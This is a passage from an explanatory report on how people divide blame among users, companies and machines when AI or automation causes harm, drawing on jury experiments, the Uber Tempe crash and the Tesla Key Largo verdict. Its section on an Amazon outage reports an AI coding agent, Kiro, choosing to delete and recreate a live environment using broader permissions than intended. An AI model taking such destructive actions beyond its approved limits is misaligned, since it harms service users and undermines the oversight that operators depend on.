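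Participants judged the two developers about equally, and gave the one that ignored its test results a blame score of about 78 out of 100. This suggests that a company gains little by choosing not to learn about its product's faults.

The comparison has a serious flaw, however, because the user's behaviour also differed between the two cases. In the case where the developer knew about the danger, the user deliberately told the AI to hack the accounts, while in the case where the developer had not run the tests, the user only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose the method. A malicious user may draw attention away from the developer, so the user's malice could have lowered the developer's blame by about as much as knowing about the danger raised it.

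The experiment is more informative about whether blame for a company replaces blame for the user. Carro and Lagnado had given other participants the same basic story without the developer. When the story included the developer, blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from about 50 to 36, while ratings of the AI stayed roughly the same. Participants scored each party separately, so the format did not force the user's score down. The user in the longer story had also left the AI unsupervised, which should have increased their blame. The drop was smaller for the user who had ordered the hacking, presumably because a developer's carelessness does not excuse deliberate theft.

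People who think of the company's failings also seem to blame the driver less. In the study by Beckers and colleagues, participants whose written explanations mentioned shortcomings of the manufacturer or the car's design assigned less responsibility to Robyn and more to the manufacturer. Those who mentioned Robyn's shortcomings did the opposite. This is only a correlation, and people may have decided whom to blame before looking for reasons. But together with the hacking experiment, it suggests that news of a defect would help the driver as well as hurt the company, at least when the driver meant no harm.

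The effect of a good or bad safety record on blame is less clear. Arnestad and colleagues' participants blamed the owner even when the automation made fewer mistakes than people, and Zhang and colleagues did not vary the driver's record. A record of similar crashes might matter much more, as the second 737 MAX accident did for Boeing, because it makes the next crash foreseeable to the company. It could also increase the blame on a driver who had heard about the earlier crashes and used the system anyway.

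### When the shares must add up

People who start with the same opinions can reach very different verdicts on the company and the user when the shares of fault must add up to 100%. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, three mock jurors judging an AI service's leak of a manuscript all began by assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their verdicts diverged once they could no longer blame the AI.

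| Mock juror | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Increased everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Gave more to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The juror in the last row blamed the company less at the end than at the start, although no new information had emerged about the victim or the user. If the manuscript's owner had lost $100,000 and each party paid in proportion to its fault, the company would owe $55,000 under the first verdict and $30,000 under the last.

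Payment can also differ from blame because people judge the two separately. In research that Nguyen and colleagues cite, participants held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected the developers to pay more. A jury that only assigns percentages of fault cannot express this difference.

Courts could let jurors assign the software a share of the fault and then add that share to the company's, as courts already do with employees. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court treated the employer as 64% at fault. Applied to the semi-autonomous car in the Australian survey, the same rule would raise the manufacturer's share from 22% to 39%, which is more than the driver's 31%.

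## Evidence from medicine, workplaces and software

Most people who drive a partially automated car have no training in supervising it, and they may have two seconds to act when it fails. A doctor who consults an AI system about a dose has trained for years and can usually think about the answer before acting on it. Observers might blame such professionals more for missing a machine's mistake because they have a better chance of catching it. But professionals can also defend themselves by showing that they followed accepted standards of good practice, a defense that few drivers have.

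### Doctors who accept or reject advice

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how potential jurors judge a doctor who uses AI. The study recruited about 2,000 American adults and analyzed answers from the 1,356 who passed its checks. In the scenario, a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer consults an AI system that the hospital uses routinely. The system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher rating means less reason to hold the doctor liable.

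*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors stood in for the independent medical experts whose opinions German courts rely on heavily.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
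|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the first experiment, accepting the AI's advice raised the doctor's rating by about 1.2 points, averaged across the four versions, while giving the standard dose raised it by about 0.7. Some legal scholars had instead expected doctors to get into trouble for following unusual advice from a computer. The doctor who overruled standard advice was rated worst in every group, though only narrowly among German adults.

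These effects had shrunk by 2023. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7. Attitudes to AI may have changed in those three years, but differences between the two samples could also explain the drop. In all three later groups, even the worst-rated doctor scored above the midpoint of the scale, so on average participants thought a careful doctor could have made any of these decisions.

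The stories also make rejecting the advice look worse than it would have at the time. When a doctor rejects the AI's advice and then harms the patient, the AI seems to have been right and it is easy to think "if only she had listened", whereas a doctor who accepts bad advice made the same mistake as the AI. Jurors do not see the cases in which a doctor saved a patient by overruling an AI, because those patients do not sue.

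In Avery's bail experiment, a judge who followed an AI's advice got a larger share of the fault than one who followed a human expert's. This is compatible with the findings of Tobia and colleagues, because Avery varied the adviser and they varied whether the doctor followed the advice. Following an AI could draw less blame than rejecting its advice, but more than following a person.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

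In driving, a machine backup can fail along with the driver. Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied this in radiology, along with the case in which the machine gets it right and the human overrules it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes their experiment, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died. The researchers used five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, what it had found and whether jurors learned its error rate. These are the results for four versions of the brain case:

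| What jurors read | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, with its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

People judged the radiologist only slightly less harshly when an AI also missed the bleed, and the 6-point difference could be due to chance in groups of this size. Awad and colleagues' drivers also got about as much blame with a machine partner as without one. But people judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI had found the bleed, even though the radiologist had made the same mistake.

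Whether this penalty is unfair depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, 20 contain a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of these along with 82 healthy scans. Of its 100 flags, 82 are false, so a radiologist who overrules a flag is usually right. If the AI flagged only two healthy scans, 18 of its 20 flags would be correct, and a radiologist who overruled one would need a very good reason. Jurors who hear only that the AI found the bleed cannot tell these situations apart.

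The error rate in the table is the false omission rate, the proportion of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic", so telling jurors this rate may have helped the radiologist by reminding them that AI makes mistakes. Or, if the rate was low, jurors may have inferred that a bleed the AI missed was hard to see. Either way, the result resembles Avery's finding that people blamed the judge less after learning how hard it is to catch an AI's mistakes.

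Hospitals can also reduce the penalty by changing how radiologists work. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI warning about a bleed. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. Some read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Others read that the radiologist had looked at it first without the AI and then again with it. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of the first group sided against the radiologist, compared with 53% of the second.

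Participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for the effort of looking twice, rather than more blame for having an extra chance to prevent the harm. Stojilović and colleagues' participants did the same when a driver had tried to avoid the crash. The 53% is also close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, which used the same case. But a second look takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons to buy the AI.

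None of these medical experiments included a human adviser. Jurors might judge a radiologist just as harshly for overruling a colleague, in which case the "AI penalty" would be a penalty for ignoring any correct warning.

### Nurses, hospital boards and IT staff

Hospitals seem to be blamed in much the same way as carmakers. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, by Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and others, compared cases in which AI contributed to harm with cases involving only a human doctor. Participants held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved and were more inclined to complain or sue. The effect was weaker when the doctor had worked interactively with the AI. That gives hospitals a reason to keep doctors visibly involved, though it might also make those doctors the first to be blamed.

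The hospital experiments in *In the loop, out of sync* suggest that failures by others do not reduce the responsibility people assign to the person closest to the patient. After an AI made a fatal mistake in ranking a patient, participants held the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to approve every decision or could only step in when necessary. Lawyers and regulators treat this distinction as important, and it affects what she could have noticed. In the second experiment, with 520 people, the researchers also varied whether the hospital had met certain conditions for meaningful human control, such as having someone who understood the system's limits. When it had not, participants held the board and the IT staff more responsible, but the nurse no less so.

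Clinicians seem to expect people to be blamed when an AI they oversee fails. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* imagined a colleague who trusts a machine's assessment of a patient who then commits suicide. The psychiatrist thought the colleague would still be at fault, because doctors are supposed to oversee the AI. Most of the Japanese ambulance staff likewise held the crew responsible for a self-driving ambulance.

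### Sharing a job with an AI

In the lending experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants divided responsibility for an unexplained mistake between an employee and a teammate, either an AI or a human colleague. They used a slider on which 50 meant an equal split and higher numbers meant more responsibility for the employee. In some versions they judged someone else in the employee's role, and in others they imagined being the employee.

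| Participants | What the team had done | Who was judged | With an AI | With a colleague | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Discriminated against applicants | Oneself | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 602 | Falsified clients' finances | Another employee | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| Same study | Mixed up file numbers | Another employee | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 296 | Lent more than clients could repay | Oneself | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
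| 601 | Discriminated against applicants | Another employee | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| Same study | Discriminated against applicants | Oneself | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

People accepted more responsibility themselves when their teammate was an AI, which is striking because they could easily have blamed the software. However, they did not accept very much. In the first study they put slightly more than half on the AI, and in the other two they took 56 and 59 points. The seriousness of the mistake made no clear difference.

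In the study that measured perceived autonomy, the AI's apparent lack of it statistically accounted for slightly less than half of the employee's extra responsibility. Participants also thought the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility, which counts against Avery's idea that people look for whoever is capable of wrongdoing. The evidence for autonomy's role is only moderately strong because participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility and may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

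Nyilasy and colleagues argue that participants had no good reason to depart from an even split. That is debatable, because a bank employee can usually question or override software, and participants who weren't told whether this one could might reasonably assume so. People also seem to have made different assumptions. In the study of falsified finances, responsibility ratings varied about twice as much when the teammate was an AI as when it was a colleague.

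### Robots, machines and tools

In *Attributing Blame to Robots*, Furlough, Stokes and Gillan (2021) had people read about a human and a robot failing at a joint task and assign blame to the human, the robot and the circumstances. The human generally got the most blame and the circumstances the least. An autonomous robot got almost as much blame as the human, while a non-autonomous robot got almost as little as the circumstances. How much people blame a robot therefore seems to depend heavily on how independent it appears.

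Just calling a device autonomous has a much smaller effect. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) wrote 24 short accident stories, most of them about workplaces, and called the device involved either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In one, a metal rod that the device is moving impales the shoulder of a worker repairing a conveyor belt. The robot label raised blame for the device by 0.29 points on a 1-to-7 scale in one study of 145 people and by 0.35 in another of 143.

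Dawtry and Callan then asked 282 people about an armed military robot that had killed a civilian girl, this time varying the robot's abilities instead of its label. The more sophisticated robot, which had better sensors and less human oversight, scored 3.5 for blame, compared with 3.0 for the simpler one. The officer who had ordered its use scored 5.0 in both cases. The operator scored 4.7 and 4.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

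Participants rated the robot and the humans separately, so they could have blamed the humans less as the robot became more autonomous, but they did not. If the same is true of bank employees, working with an AI did not make the loan officer much more blameworthy. The AI received a smaller share of the blame than a colleague would have, and because the slider split a fixed total, the difference went to the loan officer.

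By contrast, an experiment by Longin and colleagues (2023), *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked participants to judge drivers whose car helped them with spoken instructions or vibrations in the steering wheel. When an AI assistant was active, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible for a crash on a scale from −100 to 100, but still 68 points more responsible than the assistant. When the driver avoided a crash with the assistant's help, they held the two about equally responsible. Participants consistently described the assistant as a tool, even though they assigned it some responsibility.

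The researchers repeated the crash stories with 194 people and a warning device that did not use AI. Participants did not hold this device significantly more responsible when it was active. That is reasonable evidence that people will blame a device with AI for things they would not blame on one without it. The evidence that only AI reduces the driver's responsibility is weaker. The driver's rating was still 17 points lower when the ordinary device was active. The main analysis did not find this drop significant, but the sample was much smaller, and the drop's margin of error overlaps with that of the drop for the AI device.

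### An outage at Amazon

Software engineers now delegate work to AI agents that can change live systems on their own, and a dispute over an outage at Amazon shows how an employer may describe an agent's failure. In December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division, failed for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) attributed the outage to Kiro, an AI coding tool that Amazon makes and sells. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (Hart, 2026) reports that the newspaper's unnamed sources said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro normally needed two people's approval to make changes, but it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, and a human error had made these broader than expected.

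An Amazon spokesperson instead blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", as CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports. The company said such a mistake can happen with any developer tool. The Financial Times had also reported an earlier outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud division "entirely false" in its full statement, printed in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026).

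The two accounts of the December outage can both be right about its cause. The engineer's permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro decided to do so. If a new employee with the same permissions had deleted it, few people would say that the permissions were the only mistake. But deleting and rebuilding an environment is sometimes the right fix, so a sensible company restricts who can do it, and Amazon has a point that the restriction failed.

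"User error" also leaves out decisions that Amazon made before the outage. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon did not require peer review for changes by these tools before the incidents. Amazon had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and tracked whether they did. An engineer under that pressure chooses the tool less freely than someone who buys a car with Autopilot. After the incidents, Amazon made peer review mandatory and introduced staff training, which suggests that it did not think the problem was one careless person.

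This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, because blaming the user protects a product the company sells. UnitedHealth also emphasized its human reviewers when families blamed its algorithm. But Amazon's explanation did little to deflect blame from Kiro or the company. The story stayed at the top of the technology news site Techmeme for seven hours, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* (2026), and Hart's headline focused on Amazon's treatment of its employees. The engineer also stayed anonymous, unlike the drivers and pilots in most well-known accidents, so readers had no individual to be angry with. The employees who spoke to the Financial Times had their own reasons to blame the tool, since some doubted it was useful for most of their work.

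### What professional duty changes

The finding from driving that holds up best is that people still hold a human with any power to intervene responsible when the machine fails too. The radiologist was blamed only slightly less when the AI missed the same bleed, and the nurse was blamed no less because of the hospital's design failures. People also tend to blame institutions in addition to the individual, as they did the makers of semi-autonomous cars. There is less evidence that people think worse of a human for working with a machine, because the results that suggest this come mainly from questions that make people divide a fixed total of blame.

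The professions differ most from driving in how observers judge reliance on the machine. Observers blame a driver who trusts the automation and stops watching, but they tend to see a doctor who accepts an AI's advice as at least as reasonable as one who rejects it. This is probably because a careful doctor can accept advice after considering the patient's file, while a driver who looks away has stopped doing the job. A doctor who approved every recommendation without reading the file would be more like the distracted driver, and jurors might judge that doctor just as harshly.

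Professional duty therefore makes responsibility harder to escape, but it also gives people ways to show that they met that duty. Many more jurors sided with the radiologist who read the scan twice, even though that radiologist was still wrong. Doctors may soon need such evidence in court. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a report by Sokol that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, and that their reasons go beyond the fact that the AI gave it. A driver with two seconds to take over has no time to write anything down, but the cameras that now monitor drivers in new European cars could at least show whether the driver was watching the road.

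## Real crashes: investigations, prosecutions and jury verdicts

In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. A camera in the car recorded the woman in the driver's seat repeatedly looking away from the road. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber. In 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a crash in which a Tesla owner had also looked away. Both cases involved things that the experiments mostly left out, such as company records, expert witnesses and a great deal of money.

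### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel of a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, began to walk her bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a timeline of what happened next in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

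| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle that is not in its path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency but holds off braking | Looks up about a second before impact |
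| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Still moving at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never classed her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber did train its human operators for this hazard, using motorized dummies as jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones. The company therefore knew about the problem and relied on the operator to deal with it.

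Uber then gave the operator very little help. It had programmed the car to wait for one second after recognizing an emergency, since false alarms might otherwise make it brake violently. Vasquez was supposed to take over during that second, but the car didn't alert her until it had passed. If braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent a collision, the car was programmed to slow down gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

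Herzberg might have survived without that decision. The car's recorded speeds put it about 72 feet from her when the software recognized the emergency. The police calculated that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at much less than 39 mph.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a favorable result, and its simulations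 assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, the companies solved the interference by changing the frequency of Uber's radars, so the car could have had a backup brake.

Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward the bottom of the center console. In the last three minutes, she looked there 23 times. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that the phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet to report problems with the software, but the tablet recorded no input from her around the time of the crash.

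Someone watching the road would have had a clear view of Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds. That is about twice the average takeover time in Liang and colleagues' review, and it would have left nearly three seconds for braking. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez was therefore much better placed to respond than the driver in the roadworks example.

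### From "difficult to avoid" to "entirely avoidable"

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that Uber was probably not at fault. She thought the collision would have been hard to avoid in any kind of car because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. The police then released video from the car, which news sites around the world showed. In the video, Herzberg emerges from the darkness about two seconds before the impact, so many viewers must have concluded that nobody could have stopped in time.

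Investigators who went to the site at the same time of night found the visibility considerably better than in the camera's video. In a police test, an officer driving toward the site could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet away, a distance that takes almost ten seconds to cover at 45 mph. The officer was driving at only 5 mph and expected to see someone, which made the colleague easier to spot. Still, the police came to describe the crash as "entirely avoidable", as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reports, and by then they were investigating the operator.

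The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

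The evidence against Uber was extensive. In the fall of 2017, it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It recorded its operators on video but rarely watched the recordings. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It retrained nine and fired the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had given her a performance award a few months earlier.

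Visual Expert, a website about human factors, calls it surprising that the NTSB accepted so much of this and still named Vasquez's conduct as the probable cause. The objection has some merit, because the NTSB itself called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and a company that relies on a single supervisor should plan for typical effects. But streaming a show against the rules goes well beyond letting one's mind wander, and most of the other failings would not have led to Herzberg's death if Vasquez had been watching.

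The NTSB did not intend the ranking to divide blame. It does not assign fault, and US law bars its accident reports from civil suits for damages. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the collision as "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organization that had not put safety first. But someone who read only the probable cause would have learned about the phone without learning about the company's role.

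### Prosecuting the person at the wheel

In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber, Arizona prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (FreightWaves, *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*), so no jury divided the fault between the company and its operator.

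In terms of punishment, the Vasquez case is the clearest example of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the state punished only the supervising human. It is a weaker example of a person being blamed for events beyond her control, since Vasquez could have prevented the death by doing her job. Blaming her also did little for the technology's reputation. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, Uber closed its Tempe operation two months after the crash, and it sold its self-driving division in 2020.

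Criminal law also makes individuals easier to prosecute than companies. A prosecutor has to prove a guilty state of mind, and a phone that was streaming video is simple evidence of one person's negligence. At Uber, different people may have decided to remove the second operator, delay the braking and leave the videos unwatched, and each decision may have looked defensible on its own. The conviction of Airbus and Air France shows that a court can overcome this difficulty.

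California prosecutors have also charged a driver using ordinary partial automation. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway near Los Angeles with Autopilot on, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation in 2023. The sentences in both cases were lenient for crashes that killed people, possibly because the courts saw the automation as a partial excuse, but plea bargains have many causes and neither case reached a jury.

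### The crash in Key Largo

The most informative verdict so far comes from *Benavides v. Tesla*. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot, a Level 2 system, was limited to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone during a call to an airline and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked SUV, which struck a couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

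McGee never denied his part in the crash, telling the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he accepted that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed. He also knew that he, not the car, was responsible for watching for stop signs, but he believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

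The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it did not brake or sound a warning. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot switched itself off and displayed a visual alert, which was of little use because the driver was looking at the floor.

The victims' side argued that Autopilot had three design defects: it worked on roads for which Tesla's own manual said it was unsuitable, it did too little to make drivers pay attention, and the emergency brake did not respond to obstacles outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers properly. The warnings were in an electronic manual on the car's touchscreen, and the judge thought they might be hard to access (Stempel, 2025).

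The plaintiffs' best evidence probably concerned McGee's earlier trips. When a driver ignored enough warnings, the car disabled Autopilot, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, and he often got around them by shifting into park and back into drive. He had already had one on the day of the crash and was one chime away from another. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. According to Marquette Law School, one of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

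Tesla blamed McGee alone. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car could have prevented the crash in 2019, and that McGee had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator. Its lawyer told jurors that people drop their phones in any car. Before the trial, the plaintiffs' experts had conceded that McGee might have been distracted even without Autopilot, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign.

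This objection is serious, because if the crash would have happened anyway, Autopilot did not cause it. But McGee might not have reached for the phone, or searched for so long, if he had been steering. He told the jury that he expected Autopilot to help if he made a mistake, and said "in that case I feel like it failed me". Judge Beth Bloom ruled that his admissions did not automatically make him solely responsible, and left the question to the jury.

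### Dividing $129 million

In August 2025, after a three-week trial and less than a day of deliberation, the eight jurors applied comparative fault and assigned 67% to McGee and 33% to Tesla. They put the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*. The shares then work out as follows, in millions of dollars:

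| Damages | Total | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | 59.0 | 19.5 | 39.5 |
| Angulo | 70.0 | 23.1 | 46.9 |
| All compensatory damages | 129.0 | 42.6 | 86.4 |
| Punitive damages | 200.0 | 200.0 | 0 |

Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, far more than McGee, who had two thirds of the fault. He does not have to pay the $86.4 million because he was not a defendant in this trial. The victims had sued him separately and settled for an undisclosed sum.

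The same percentages could have led to quite different payments elsewhere. Some legal systems use joint and several liability, which lets victims collect all their losses from any party at fault. Tesla would then have owed the full $129 million in compensation. The rules also differ when the driver is the victim. If a driver lost $10 million in a crash and a jury found him 67% at fault and the manufacturer 33%, he would receive $3.3 million in California. Under a rule that Florida adopted in 2023, most people who are more than half at fault for their own injuries receive nothing. He would get $5 million there if he were found 50% at fault but nothing at 51%, so even a small tendency among jurors to blame drivers could lose him the whole award.

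Compensatory damages make up for a loss, but the jury also awarded punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a jury that found the driver mainly responsible had no basis for punishing the company, but a defendant can play a smaller part in causing a harm and still have behaved outrageously. The jury's percentages of fault had to add up to 100, so it could not use them to express a low opinion of both parties. With the punitive award, it could condemn Tesla without reducing McGee's share.

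Whether Tesla deserved punitive damages is a separate question, because Florida law requires a manufacturer to have shown something close to a reckless disregard for human life. Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect* (2023) reports that a Florida judge allowed a claim for punitive damages in another fatal Autopilot case that year. A state appeal court ruled against that claim in 2025, and Tesla argues that the evidence in the two cases was essentially the same.

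Some of the jurors' anger may have had little to do with the crash. According to Michigan Public (2025), they heard that Tesla had denied having data from the car that the plaintiffs' forensic expert later recovered. They also heard Elon Musk's boasts about the technology and evidence about other accidents. Tesla says all this prejudiced them, and that the court had already rejected the claim that the company hid evidence in bad faith. However, Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations over the data.

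The judge also dismissed one juror during the trial over social media posts attacking Musk. If Alicke and colleagues are right about how dislike affects blame, a company with a famous owner faces a real risk that jurors who dislike him will blame it more. Musk also has many admirers, so jurors' feelings about him could instead have helped the company.

### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had offered no new arguments, according to The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash*. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August.

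Tesla wants the court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Failing that, it wants smaller punitive damages. Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla and say Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation Tesla owes. That would be about $128 million, for a total of about $170 million. Tesla argues that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than the compensation, which would bring the total to about $85 million.

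Business groups have also taken Tesla's side. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes a company for adding one safety feature without adding several more, and that this will discourage manufacturers from adding any. It also points out that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane might brake for hazards that are not there and be hit from behind.

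The point about braking is sound, and Uber also worried about false alarms. But it does not help Tesla much with the other two alleged defects, because keeping Autopilot off unsuitable roads, or locking out a driver after his twentieth strikeout, would not make the car brake for obstacles that aren't there. The argument about innovation assumes that Autopilot made driving safer overall, and one crash can't settle whether it did.

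### Trials that Tesla won and cases that it settled

Tesla had won two jury trials over Autopilot in California in 2023. In the first, a woman said that Autopilot had steered her car into a median. Jurors told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself. The other case, in which the driver had been drinking, was the first over a fatal Autopilot crash to go to trial. In both cases the people hurt had been in the Tesla. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had never seen a warning or chosen to rely on the car, which probably made jurors more sympathetic to their claim.

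Most other lawsuits never reach a jury. Tesla settled just before trial with the family of a man named Huang, who was playing a game on his phone when his car hit a highway barrier. Fortune (2025) reports that many similar cases ended in settlements or dismissals, and that Tesla could have settled with Benavides Leon's family and Angulo for $60 million but refused.

In September 2026, Tesla settled a case over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a fire truck in February 2023 with Autopilot on. The truck was blocking a Californian highway with its lights flashing. According to the car's data, he had reportedly kept a hand on the wheel for most of the 12 minutes that Autopilot had been active. This does not prove that he was watching the road, but there was no dropped phone or television show to explain the crash. A trial would have been especially useful to researchers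 because the jury would have had to judge a driver and a machine that both failed to react to the same obvious obstacle, much as in Awad and colleagues' stories.

The judge in that case, Vince Chhabria, had allowed the family to claim that Tesla misrepresented its product, and had called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case*. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim early on, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they could support a case, so Chhabria did not find that the name had misled Martinez or anyone else. The trial was due to start on October 26. The settlement terms are secret, so we do not know how much of the fault Tesla was prepared to pay for.

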